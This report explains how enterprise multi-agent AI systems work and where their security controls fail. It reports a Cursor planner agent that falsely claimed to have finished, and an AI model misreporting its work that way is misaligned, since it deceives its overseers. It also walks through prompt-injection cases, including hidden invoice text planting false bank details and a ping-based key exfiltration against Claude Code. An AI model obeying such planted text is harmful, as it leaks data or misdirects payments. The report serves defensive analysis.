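# Securing multi-agent AI systems in enterprises: planners, workers and delegated credentials

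## How single agents became planners with many workers

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI programs share one job. Commonly, one program, the planner, splits the job into tasks and starts other programs, the workers, to carry them out. Workers read documents, query databases or write code, and most stop running once they return a result. Companies use these systems for research, software development and office work. To do this work, the workers need access to the company's files and accounts, sometimes including accounts that can move money, and an outsider who takes control of a worker gets some of that access. Securing the system means deciding what each worker may do, giving it proof of that permission, checking how it uses the permission and revoking it afterwards.

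### Agents, tools and credentials

Planners and workers are both agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent as a large language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. A language model on its own only produces text, so ordinary software, usually called a harness, runs the tools. The harness gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or running a command. When the model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context (all the text the model can take in at one time). The harness then runs the model again on the longer context, and the loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a request.

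Say a clerk in accounts asks an agent whether the company has paid a certain invoice. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the invoice and looks up its number in the ledger. It finds nothing, so it searches again by amount, finds the payment and reports the date. Nobody scripted these steps in advance. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software.

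The ledger accepts only requests that carry a credential, a secret or token that proves the holder may act there. The clerk's credential is a password. The harness can use the clerk's access, in which case the ledger records the request as the clerk's, or it can use a key that an administrator has issued to the agent itself. An account or key that belongs to software rather than a person is a non-human identity. Companies had many of these before AI agents. For example, the program that backs up the ledger every night logs in under one.

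Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a line to its invoice in white type on a white page, telling whoever processes it to email the full supplier list to an outside address. The clerk can't see the line, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the invoice. Because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, the agent may well obey it. This is called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

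The supplier in this story never had access to the supplier list, but the agent did. Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the classic case, described by the programmer Norm Hardy in 1988, a compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer to run, had permission to write in a directory that also held billing records. A user with no right to change those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Checking credentials doesn't catch this, since every credential involved is genuine.

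### From one agent to a planner with workers

The invoice agent works through its steps one at a time, and everything it reads stays in its context. This works for one invoice, but a question that needs hundreds of lookups is slow to answer and eventually fills the context.

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how it gets around this. In its Research feature, a user's question goes to a lead agent, which this report calls a planner. The planner works out an approach and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and the plan could otherwise be lost. It then starts workers, typically three to five at once, each with its own context and the ability to call several tools in parallel. The workers search, filter what they find and report back. The planner reads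 the reports and either starts more workers or stops. Another agent then matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a planner running Claude Opus 4 with workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The planner divided the companies among its workers and got the right answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

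That is a relative gain on a test the company wrote for itself. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ..." In its analysis of performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the winning design probably used something like four times as many tokens as the losing one. The design still matters, because a single agent can't easily use that many tokens before its context fills up, and giving each agent a separate context gets around that limit.

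The planner delegated poorly at first. Early versions started 50 workers for simple questions. When the planner gave workers only a short instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the planner's instructions. The planner must give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It should use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, 2 to 4 workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 workers only for complex research.

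Anthropic also said the design did not suit jobs in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding. Seven months later, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, had hundreds of agents writing one piece of software together. Its engineer Wilson Lin described how the company achieved this in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

Cursor began without a planner. Its agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task by letting only one write to the file at a time. But agents held the lock too long or never released it, and some wrote to the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, it slowed twenty agents to the output of two or three, and they spent most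 of their time waiting.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but the system rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents both saw that a task was free, the first to write got it, and the second had to read the file again and pick another task. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. They kept working for long stretches without making progress.

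Organizing the agents into a hierarchy worked. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers took one task each, ignored everything else and submitted their changes when they had finished. At the end of each cycle, another agent, the judge, decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could now run at once on the same code with few conflicts. Cursor set the system to build a web browser from scratch, and in close to a week it wrote more than a million lines of code across 1,000 files.

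Developers were sceptical of the browser, partly because its code at first came without build instructions. After Cursor added them, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) built a working browser from the code on his own machine, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. Pages were legible and mostly correct, with a garbled tab name and some unstyled buttons. In a report for Fortune, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) judged that such swarms were not ready for business use because they were buggy and expensive and raised worries about vulnerabilities and data leaks.

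Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a later version in which one agent had to plan, explore, start workers, review their code, merge it and decide when the job was done. It slept at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't. The final version gave each agent much less to do. The top planner writes no code. Each worker has its own copy of the code, has no information about the larger system and doesn't communicate with other agents while it works. When it finishes, it writes one handoff note describing what it did and any concerns, and the system passes the note to the planner that set the task.

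Cursor dropped the judge during development. It also dropped an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The finished system made 10 million tool calls in a week, an average of more than sixteen a second, and Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors in exchange for that speed. Accepting those errors is sensible for an experimental browser but would be strange for a system that pays bills.

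### Swarms become a product

Lin's agents ran on a harness that Cursor had built for its own research. Within days of his first post, anyone with a suitable subscription could start something similar by typing a request. On January 27, 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released Kimi K2.5 with a mode called Agent Swarm. Moonshot said the mode could use up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, and run up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

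The word "swarm" now has a fairly exact meaning. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as planners, uses it only for systems in which a single planner creates workers while the job is running, gives them different roles and tools as needed, and runs them in parallel. Cursor's system does not strictly meet this definition because it has sub-planners, but there too nobody knows at the start which workers will exist, and this is the feature that matters most for security.

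Anthropic and Cursor taught their planners to delegate mainly through written instructions. Moonshot trained its planner to do it, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. Only the planner learns, while the workers stay fixed. The score has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting workers) + λ₂ × (share of workers' tasks finished) + (success of the whole job)

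The first term rewards the planner for starting workers, because an untrained planner tends to do everything in sequence even when workers are available. On its own, this reward leads the planner to start many workers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards only tasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the success of the whole job counts.

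Moonshot also measures time in an unusual way, which helps explain why a hundred workers don't make a job a hundred times faster. For each stage, it adds the planner's steps to those of the slowest worker, and then it adds up the stages. If the planner takes 2 steps and three workers take 5, 7 and 20, the stage counts as 22 steps. Splitting the 20-step task evenly between two workers would reduce that to 12, while adding workers to the two shorter tasks wouldn't reduce it at all.

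Moonshot AI raised the limits in April 2026, and its current product guide, *Agent Swarm*, gives a maximum of 300 workers and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. The mode now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3. In one demonstration it started 300 workers to find the three leading creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The stated speed-up is still about 4.5 times, even with three times as many workers. That figure may be out of date, but it could also be unchanged because the slowest worker determines when the task finishes.

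None of this engineering was new, but Stanley argues in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era* that once a swarm is a product feature, it becomes an easy option for developers, analysts and attackers. Other products offer the same pattern in a more modest form. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey of how developers train planners, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users define their own workers.

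Business software vendors made the same change in the autumn of 2026. In October the Canadian company Cohere launched North 2, an agent platform with rebuilt orchestration and caps on token spending, as Riley (2026) reports in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform*. Such caps make sense when a single request can use fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Google unveiled its Gemini agent for office work the same month. VentureBeat's *Google launches its Gemini Agent for Workspace* (2026) reports that the agent sends routine, high-volume sub-tasks to cheaper models and keeps a stronger one for complex synthesis. In November Microsoft pitched agentic AI that would work across a whole company, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026). Amazon's cloud division announced its own agent products at the start of December. In *AWS Finally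 Brings the AI Fight*, the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) reads them as a bid to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing.

The largest numbers of agents have been used in research. Live Science reported in *'Predatory behavior'* that in September 2026 OpenAI deployed 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that they solved it. According to OpenAI's own account, which Willison quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens in about 88 hours. That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. Because this was a laboratory's run on an unreleased model, it is a poor guide to what an accounts department will do next year. A few hundred workers is a better guess, since Moonshot already sells that to subscribers.

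### Why workers live for minutes

A planner may run for days, while a worker is usually built to do one task and then end, for good engineering reasons.

Agents work better with a fresh context. An agent that handles a large job alone has to keep track of both the overall goal and the details of its current step, and over time it loses track of one or the other. In a swarm, the planner's context never fills with detail, and the worker can devote all of its context to one narrow piece. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suspects that this contributes more to the success of swarms than working in parallel does. If he's right, it makes little sense to keep a worker alive for a second task, because its context would still be cluttered with the first. Even designers who want long-lived agents end up replacing them. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a talk by Clement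 Pang, whose open-source system Intent lets an old agent retire once it has briefed a new one.

Speed is the more obvious reason for using many workers. Anthropic found that starting workers in parallel and letting each call several tools at once cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90%. Short tasks also make failures easier to recover from, because if one worker in several hundred gets stuck, the planner loses a few minutes of work and can hand the task to another.

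Separating planners from workers can also save money. A planner needs a strong model to make the difficult decisions, but a worker with clear instructions can often use a cheaper one. In mid-2026, Cursor measured the difference by having swarms of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual alone. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, as worker, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Both versions eventually passed every test in a suite that the agents had never seen.

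However, cheap workers don't guarantee a cheap run. When Cursor kept Composer 2.5 as the worker and made the more expensive Fable 5 the planner, the planner's cost fell slightly, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the total cost was substantially higher. These are a vendor's figures for one programming task, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over to other work. But workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and that general pattern likely will carry over, so using a cheaper model for the workers saves the most.

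### Two hundred workers and a stack of invoices

In a hypothetical example, a company has to check at the end of each month that the invoices from its 200 suppliers match its own records. A finance manager gives the job to a planner, which starts 200 workers, one for each supplier.

Each worker runs for four minutes and makes ten tool calls. It reads the attachment its supplier emailed, queries the ledger for the matching orders and payments, and reports to the planner whether the figures agree. None of these 200 workers can make payments. A separate worker can submit payments, and it acts on what the planner passes to it.

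One agent working through the suppliers in turn at the same pace would need 800 minutes, or more than thirteen hours. If all 200 workers run at once, they finish their part in four minutes. In that time they make 2,000 tool calls, or 500 a minute, and the ledger has to check that the calling program is authorized for each call it receives. A worker has probably ceased to exist by the time an administrator opens the log to see what it did, which is one reason controls designed for a single long-running agent are a poor fit.

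The attachments come from outside the company, so any of two hundred suppliers, or anyone who has broken into one of their mailboxes, can send text to a worker with access to the ledger. That worker sends its conclusions to the planner, which passes its own conclusions to the one worker that can move money.

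## What single-agent controls assume and where a swarm breaks them

A company that runs a single agent usually filters the text the agent reads, gives it a fixed list of tools, runs it under one account, asks a person to approve risky actions and keeps a log of each session. If the company in the invoice example had given all 200 suppliers to one agent, these five controls would have worked fairly well. The agent would have acted under one name and made a tool call every 24 seconds, slowly enough for a person to more or less follow along. When 200 workers do the same job in four minutes, each control becomes less effective.

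### Input filtering

An input filter is a program, often a small language model, that looks for planted instructions in text before the agent reads it. It can only catch what passes through it, so whoever installs one assumes they know where outside text comes in, which for the invoice job is the mailbox.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that filters of this kind have failed against attackers who adapt to them, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on a model. It is a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan AI and several universities.

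So suppose that, after filtering, each invoice still has a 1% chance of hijacking the worker that reads it. The figure is invented, and it covers both the chance that the invoice carries an attack and the chance that the attack works. Each worker escapes with probability 0.99. If the workers fail independently of one another, all 200 escape with probability 0.99^200, about 13%, and the chance that at least one doesn't is

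1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

A better filter brings this down, but the company runs the job every month, which makes 2,400 workers a year.

| Chance per invoice | At least one hijacking in a month | At least one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 21% |

One agent reading all 200 invoices would face the same 87% risk, because the risk depends on the number of invoices, not the number of workers. The single agent is worse off in one respect, because if the third invoice hijacks it, the planted text can stay in its context while it handles the other 197, whereas a hijacked worker handles one supplier and then ends.

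A swarm adds reports between agents, which the mailbox filter never checks. The planner reads 200 of them, each from a model that has just read an outsider's document. Suppose hidden text in the invoice from supplier 137 makes its worker report that the supplier has a new bank account. A second filter in front of the planner would probably let that report through, since an uncompromised worker would write the same sentence if the supplier really had changed banks.

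### Why hijackings cluster

The 87% figure holds only if the workers are independent, and they aren't, because all 200 run the same model with the same instructions. Wording that works on one will probably work on the others. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, names shared models, prompts and sources of evidence as causes of correlated behavior.

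Suppliers might instead fall into 20 groups of ten, with each group sending its invoices through a different billing service. An attacker who breaks into one service can then plant the same text in ten invoices, and all ten workers react alike. If each group has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a month, the chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − 0.99^20, or only 18%, but each one affects ten workers. At the extreme, all 200 workers read one shared document, such as the company's guide to reconciling invoices, and the chance drops to 1%, but a successful attack hijacks all of them.

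The average number of hijacked workers is two a month in all three cases, so clustering makes incidents rarer and larger than the simple calculation suggests. Their size is the bigger problem here, because a planner that receives the same false statement from ten workers may take it as confirmed. Yang and colleagues point out that agreement between agents doesn't by itself show independent support. The same applies to adding a second worker to check the first, if both run the same model and read the same invoice.

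### A fixed list of tools

For a single agent, an administrator can list the permitted tools and consider the worst way they could be misused. That assessment depends on how well the administrator knows what each tool can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. The attacker hid a prompt in a code file instructing the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

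That case involved one agent with one list. In a swarm, a planner decides during the job which workers to start, so the administrator has to write a list without knowing who will use it or for what. A simple solution is to give every worker access to every tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as typical even of single agents, which can usually call all of their tools whether or not the task requires them. In the invoice job, it would give 200 workers that read documents from outside access to the payment tool.

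The company in the example avoided this mistake by keeping payments with a separate worker. But a tool list only governs which tools a worker can call directly. The worker for supplier 137 has no payment tool, but it reports to the planner, which instructs the worker that does, so its report can influence payments. An administrator who sees only a mailbox tool and a ledger query on the first worker's list will wrongly conclude that the worst it can do is look at the wrong records.

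### One service account with permissions set at deployment

A service account is a non-human identity that an administrator creates for a program, with permissions that stay the same until someone changes them. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that current access controls were built for a human who acts, delegates authority explicitly and has fixed permissions. A single agent on a narrow job is similar enough to this for the controls to be useful.

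If 200 workers, each handling one supplier, share an account, that account must be able to read all 200 suppliers' records, so every worker can read them all. This allows 40,000 worker-supplier pairings when the job needs only 200. The single agent needed access to every supplier, but each worker needs access to only one, so a shared account loses the main security benefit of splitting the job.

The shared account also makes the workers indistinguishable in the ledger, because all 2,000 requests arrive under one name. An administrator who wants to stop worker 137 has to disable the account, which also stops the other 199 workers.

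### Human approval

At ten seconds per decision, a person would need five hours and 33 minutes to approve 2,000 tool calls. To keep up with the workers' 500 calls a minute, the company would need 84 people reviewing calls without a pause.

Nearly all of the calls only read data, so a sensible setup requires approval only for payments. If the job leads to one payment per supplier, the reviewer has 200 decisions to make, which take 33 minutes at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is enough to glance at an amount, but not to open the invoice and compare the bank details with last month's. If that check takes two minutes, the reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes, which offsets a good part of the time the swarm saved.

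Reviewers need the right information as much as they need time. The payment request for supplier 137 shows a name, an amount and an account number, all of which came through the planner. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe approval screens that show one agent's stated intention but not the calls other agents make as a result, because no single view contains the whole sequence. They also expect reviewers who face too many requests to start approving without looking. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they drafted their list of threats with generative AI before an expert reviewed it. It is better established that people misunderstand permission prompts and let harmful programs through, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts among the old lessons of computer security.

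Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off. That seems fine when an agent is reading a ledger, but not when it is paying a supplier at a new account. The reviewer of such a payment should see the original invoice and the old account number, not just the planner's summary.

### A log per session

A single agent's session log records what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned. When something goes wrong, the log contains both the cause and the effect, in order, so an investigator can trace a bad payment back to the invoice that caused it.

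The swarm leaves 202 logs: one from the planner, one from each of the 200 workers and one from the worker that pays. Worker 137's log shows that it read an invoice and reported a change of bank account. The planner's log shows that it received 200 reports and sent out some payment details. The paying worker's log shows that it made a payment on the planner's instructions. These entries would look the same in an honest run. Yang and colleagues find the same pattern in published attacks that pass through trusted agents to a privileged tool. Each step looks valid, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request's origin across the whole run.

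An investigator needs to know which report led to which instruction, and merging the logs by time doesn't show this. Eight entries a second from 200 unrelated tasks are interleaved, so neighboring lines are usually unrelated. A log built around one session also has no field for linking a report to an instruction. Many companies can't even do the simpler job of recording everything. By Zorz's figures, only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

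### Where the extra exposure comes from

A swarm is more exposed than a single agent in three ways, and a company can do more about some of them than others.

Untrusted text can enter a swarm in more places than it can enter a single agent, partly because a swarm reads more documents. A company that can check 200 suppliers in four minutes will soon want to check delivery notes and contracts too, and each added document gives an attacker another chance. The company can limit this exposure by having worker agents read less.

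A swarm also uses more credentials than a single agent if each worker gets its own. This can reduce the damage from a stolen credential, provided that the company limits each worker's credential to one supplier and it expires after four minutes. A thief could then read one supplier's records for those four minutes, whereas the single agent's credential would give access to the records of 200 suppliers for thirteen hours. But two hundred broad credentials that nobody remembers to cancel would be much worse than one.

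A single agent has no counterpart to the messages that agents in a swarm send each other. The planner treats a worker's report as trusted findings, and the payment worker treats the planner's message as an instruction. Without a check, a sentence from an outsider's invoice gains authority each time an agent passes it on. Common advice about outsiders misses this. *When AI agents interact*, from Australia's National AI Centre, tells companies to assume that an agent may come under attack if it connects to anonymous people, their services or their agents, and to limit what it can reach. The 200 workers that read attachments fit this description well enough. The payment worker connects to nobody outside the company, so the advice would not apply to it, even though it acts on text that came from 200 outsiders.

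### Are these risks new, or inherited?

Some writers doubt that agents need much new thinking. Cosgrove (2026), chief marketing officer of the email security vendor Mimecast, argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. English makes the case at more length in *AI Agents Aren’t Creating Security Problems, They’re Revealing Them*, written for Centric Consulting, which advises companies on such matters.

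English describes how access controls decay. Companies copy one employee's permissions to the next, people keep their old access when they change jobs, and somebody shares a folder "temporarily" and forgets about it. This did limited harm while employees rarely looked at most of what they could open, but an agent asked about the sales forecast may also read the salary spreadsheet stored next to it, because it has permission and doesn't recognize that the spreadsheet is irrelevant. English recommends treating an agent like a new hire, with a defined role, a named human owner, no more access than the job requires and a regular review.

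Much of this advice is right, and most companies would gain more from following it than from buying products marketed as "agentic". *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review. Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it has an interest in a low number, but the finding is plausible.

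Researchers also agree that the principles are old. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes its principles from a list that Saltzer and Schroeder drew up in the 1970s, and states that only their application to agents is new. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* matches each of eleven real attacks on agents to a principle that security engineers already knew.

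The paper's summary marks a failure to control where information flows in all eleven attacks. It marks only six as breaches of least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. This weakens the inheritance view, because if inherited access were the whole problem, all eleven should have involved such a breach. Even in these attacks on single agents, trimming permissions would have left part of the problem in place.

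Government agencies treat the risks of agentic AI as partly inherited and partly new. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from allied countries, discusses the weaknesses agents inherit from language models and, separately, the larger attack surface that agents create. In introducing the guidance, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that autonomy and interconnectedness bring new risks and advised companies to manage them within their existing security frameworks. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, the guidance concludes that the risks "extend beyond those associated with traditional software or GenAI."

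The people who stress novelty have interests too. Yang and colleagues work at Johns Hopkins and Nanyang Technological University, and academics benefit more from identifying a new class of failure than from describing an old one. Muruaga, an independent researcher, is proposing his own authorization system. Nguyen and colleagues wrote for Crew Scaler, a nonprofit in formation, responding to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. They conclude that existing frameworks fall short. So it's better to test the inheritance view on cases than to count who holds it.

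#### Composition across workers

Suppose the company follows English's advice completely. Each worker can read one supplier's attachment and that supplier's lines in the ledger. The payment worker can only submit payments. A reviewer checks all the accounts and finds no excess access. The false bank account from supplier 137 still reaches the payment worker through two ordinary messages.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general version. Write cl(A) for everything an agent with the abilities A can bring about, including whatever its abilities unlock in combination. Let there be one rule: abilities u and v together unlock a forbidden result f. Then

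f ∉ cl({u}) and f ∉ cl({v}), but f ∈ cl({u, v})

An agent with only u and an agent with only v are each safe alone but unsafe together. This counterexample, which the paper calls minimal, shows that certifying each agent separately does not establish that the system is safe. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the idea to customer service at a telephone company, where a billing agent and a payment agent are safe individually but not in combination. Whether two agents combine in this way depends on what they can pass to each other, and in the invoice job the planner constantly passes things along.

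Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave the same harmful browser tasks to a single agent and to several multi-agent arrangements, all running GPT-4o. The single agent completed 10% of the tasks. A planner with one worker completed 5%, so adding a planner can help. A planner with two workers that divided the same browser tools between them completed 38%. A worker that sees only "click here" has little chance of noticing what the task is for. Stronger models mostly completed few of the tasks, with GPT-5.4 at 3% or less in every arrangement. The attacker in these tests was a malicious user giving orders, not a supplier hiding text in an invoice, so the exact numbers don't transfer to that case. But the tests show that the share of harmful tasks completed can nearly quadruple without anyone gaining additional access.

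The failure is probably not new, as a defender of the inheritance view could point out. Fraudsters were sending companies false bank details long before there were agents, and a clerk who passed them on to the person making payments played the same part as the worker and the planner. The payment worker is a confused deputy, a problem Hardy described in 1988. But this doesn't justify the remedy, because both the clerk and the payer would have passed a review of who has access to what. Companies dealt with false bank details by phoning the supplier to check the transaction.

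#### Delegation decided at run time

Access reviews also assume that an agent will still exist when its review is due. English treats an agent like a new hire, with an owner and scheduled reviews. But the planner creates 200 workers that are all gone within four minutes, and a reviewer at the end of the quarter will find none of the 600 that have existed by then. English addresses part of the problem by wanting every action to be traceable to a person once agents start triggering other agents, but naming an owner for each worker doesn't determine how much access the planner should have given it.

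Cloud software has long started hundreds of copies of a program and shut them down minutes later, but somebody wrote that program beforehand, so an administrator could work out what it needed and set permissions to match. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can ask for permissions when the user installs it. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the agent works. In a swarm, the planner also writes tasks for workers after it has begun reading other workers' reports. If the report from supplier 137 leads the planner to start one more worker to "update the supplier's details," no administrator will have considered what that worker should be able to do.

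Existing standards help with only part of this. Muruaga points out that OAuth, the most common way for one program to act on a user's behalf, has an extension that can record a chain of delegation, showing that a worker acted for a planner that acted for a manager. But this record doesn't limit the worker's permissions. Unless other software reduces them at each step, the worker can end up with everything the planner had. A company therefore has to review the rule the planner uses to grant access, because the workers are gone before anyone could review them.

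## Taking stock of agents and their access as they spread through a company

A company can't review how a planner grants access unless someone there knows the planner exists. Often nobody responsible for security knows, because an agent can start work without anyone buying it, installing it or asking for approval.

### How agents get into a company

Employees build many of a company's agents. Suppose a sales manager sets up an agent in the company's customer-record system to draft follow-up emails. The agent needs to read her mailbox, so she clicks "allow" in a permission window. This creates an OAuth grant, which lasts until someone revokes it. The agent now works with her access, and its actions appear in the logs under her name. The grant may still be active after she has lost interest in the agent and left her job in sales.

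*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Nudge Security sells software for tracking AI agents. Among customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, including Atlassian's Rovo Agents, Zapier Agents and ChatGPT Agents. More than half of these customers had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own administration screen. Because the agents run on the platforms' computers, software that monitors company laptops doesn't detect them. Agents that use an employee's login also don't show up in the identity provider, the system that manages a company's accounts.

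The access that companies grant to AI tools is valuable to thieves. In 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had given Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

Other agents arrive in updates to software the company already uses. In August 2026 Salesforce launched Slack Code, which lets a user call a coding agent into a Slack conversation. The agent reads the conversation, writes code and opens a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) points out that a security team has no natural moment to review such an agent, because nobody decided to adopt it. The article promotes a report by the security vendor Reco, which counted about 1,280 products containing AI across the environments it studied. Only about 282 used single sign-on, the shared company login,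 so by default identity providers have no record of the other thousand or so. Many of those probably contain no agent, so the number of hidden agents is likely smaller.

Teams then connect agents to one another. The support team lets its agent ask the finance team's agent about refunds, and finance lets its agent ask another one about contracts. Even if each team approved its own agent, nobody approved the support agent's new ability to get answers drawn from contracts.

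### How common this is

Estimates of how many companies use AI at all vary widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used it in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Britain's Office for National Statistics cites surveys of senior executives in which about 78% of American firms reported using some form of AI. Part of the gap arises because executives report any use in the firm, while the lower estimates count direct use by workers or particular departments.

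In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% of businesses used AI and only 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. Agents are much more common in large companies. In McKinsey's survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and may benefit from reporting high adoption, but it has no obvious reason to make agents look insecure.

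Most surveys of what agents can reach come from security vendors, which have a commercial interest in the findings. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, ran one for Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for another, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covers a survey by a large security company. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one by the research firm Vanson Bourne.

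| Survey | Respondents and date | Company with an interest | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security paid and helped write the questions | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year; 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit paid and helped write the questions | 43% run agents under shared service accounts, 31% under human identities; 74% say agents often get more access than they need |
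| Riley | 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, published November 2026 | Palo Alto Networks published the results | 53% log agent activity under a developer's identity or token; 9% can find ungoverned AI automatically |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published October 2026 | An executive at the security vendor Illumio comments | 84% claim to see how AI reaches their data and systems; about a quarter had an agent connect to a system without approval |
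| Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, published November 2026 | The head of Avanade, an IT consultancy, comments | Among companies that deployed or scaled AI fast, 25% report losing visibility, control or agent permissions |

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had found some they didn't know about. At least half must have given both answers (82 + 68 − 100 = 50). The answers can both be true, although the Alliance presents them as a contradiction. A company that looks for agents will find some, and it then has better grounds for confidence than a company that never looked. A respondent who found one forgotten script would also count toward the 82% as much as one who found an unknown agent with access to payments, and a vendor of discovery software has little incentive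 to separate the two.

The same caution applies to a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the agent-security vendor Zenity paid for. It found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, which could mean anything from opening the wrong folder to moving money.

The finding that agents borrow identities is better supported, because it doesn't depend on one survey. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that only 36% of the companies in the Aembit survey gave agents a dedicated identity. With 228 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on such figures, and the respondents may not have been typical. But Palo Alto Networks found the same practice among developers, and Nudge Security observed it directly in its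 customers' systems.

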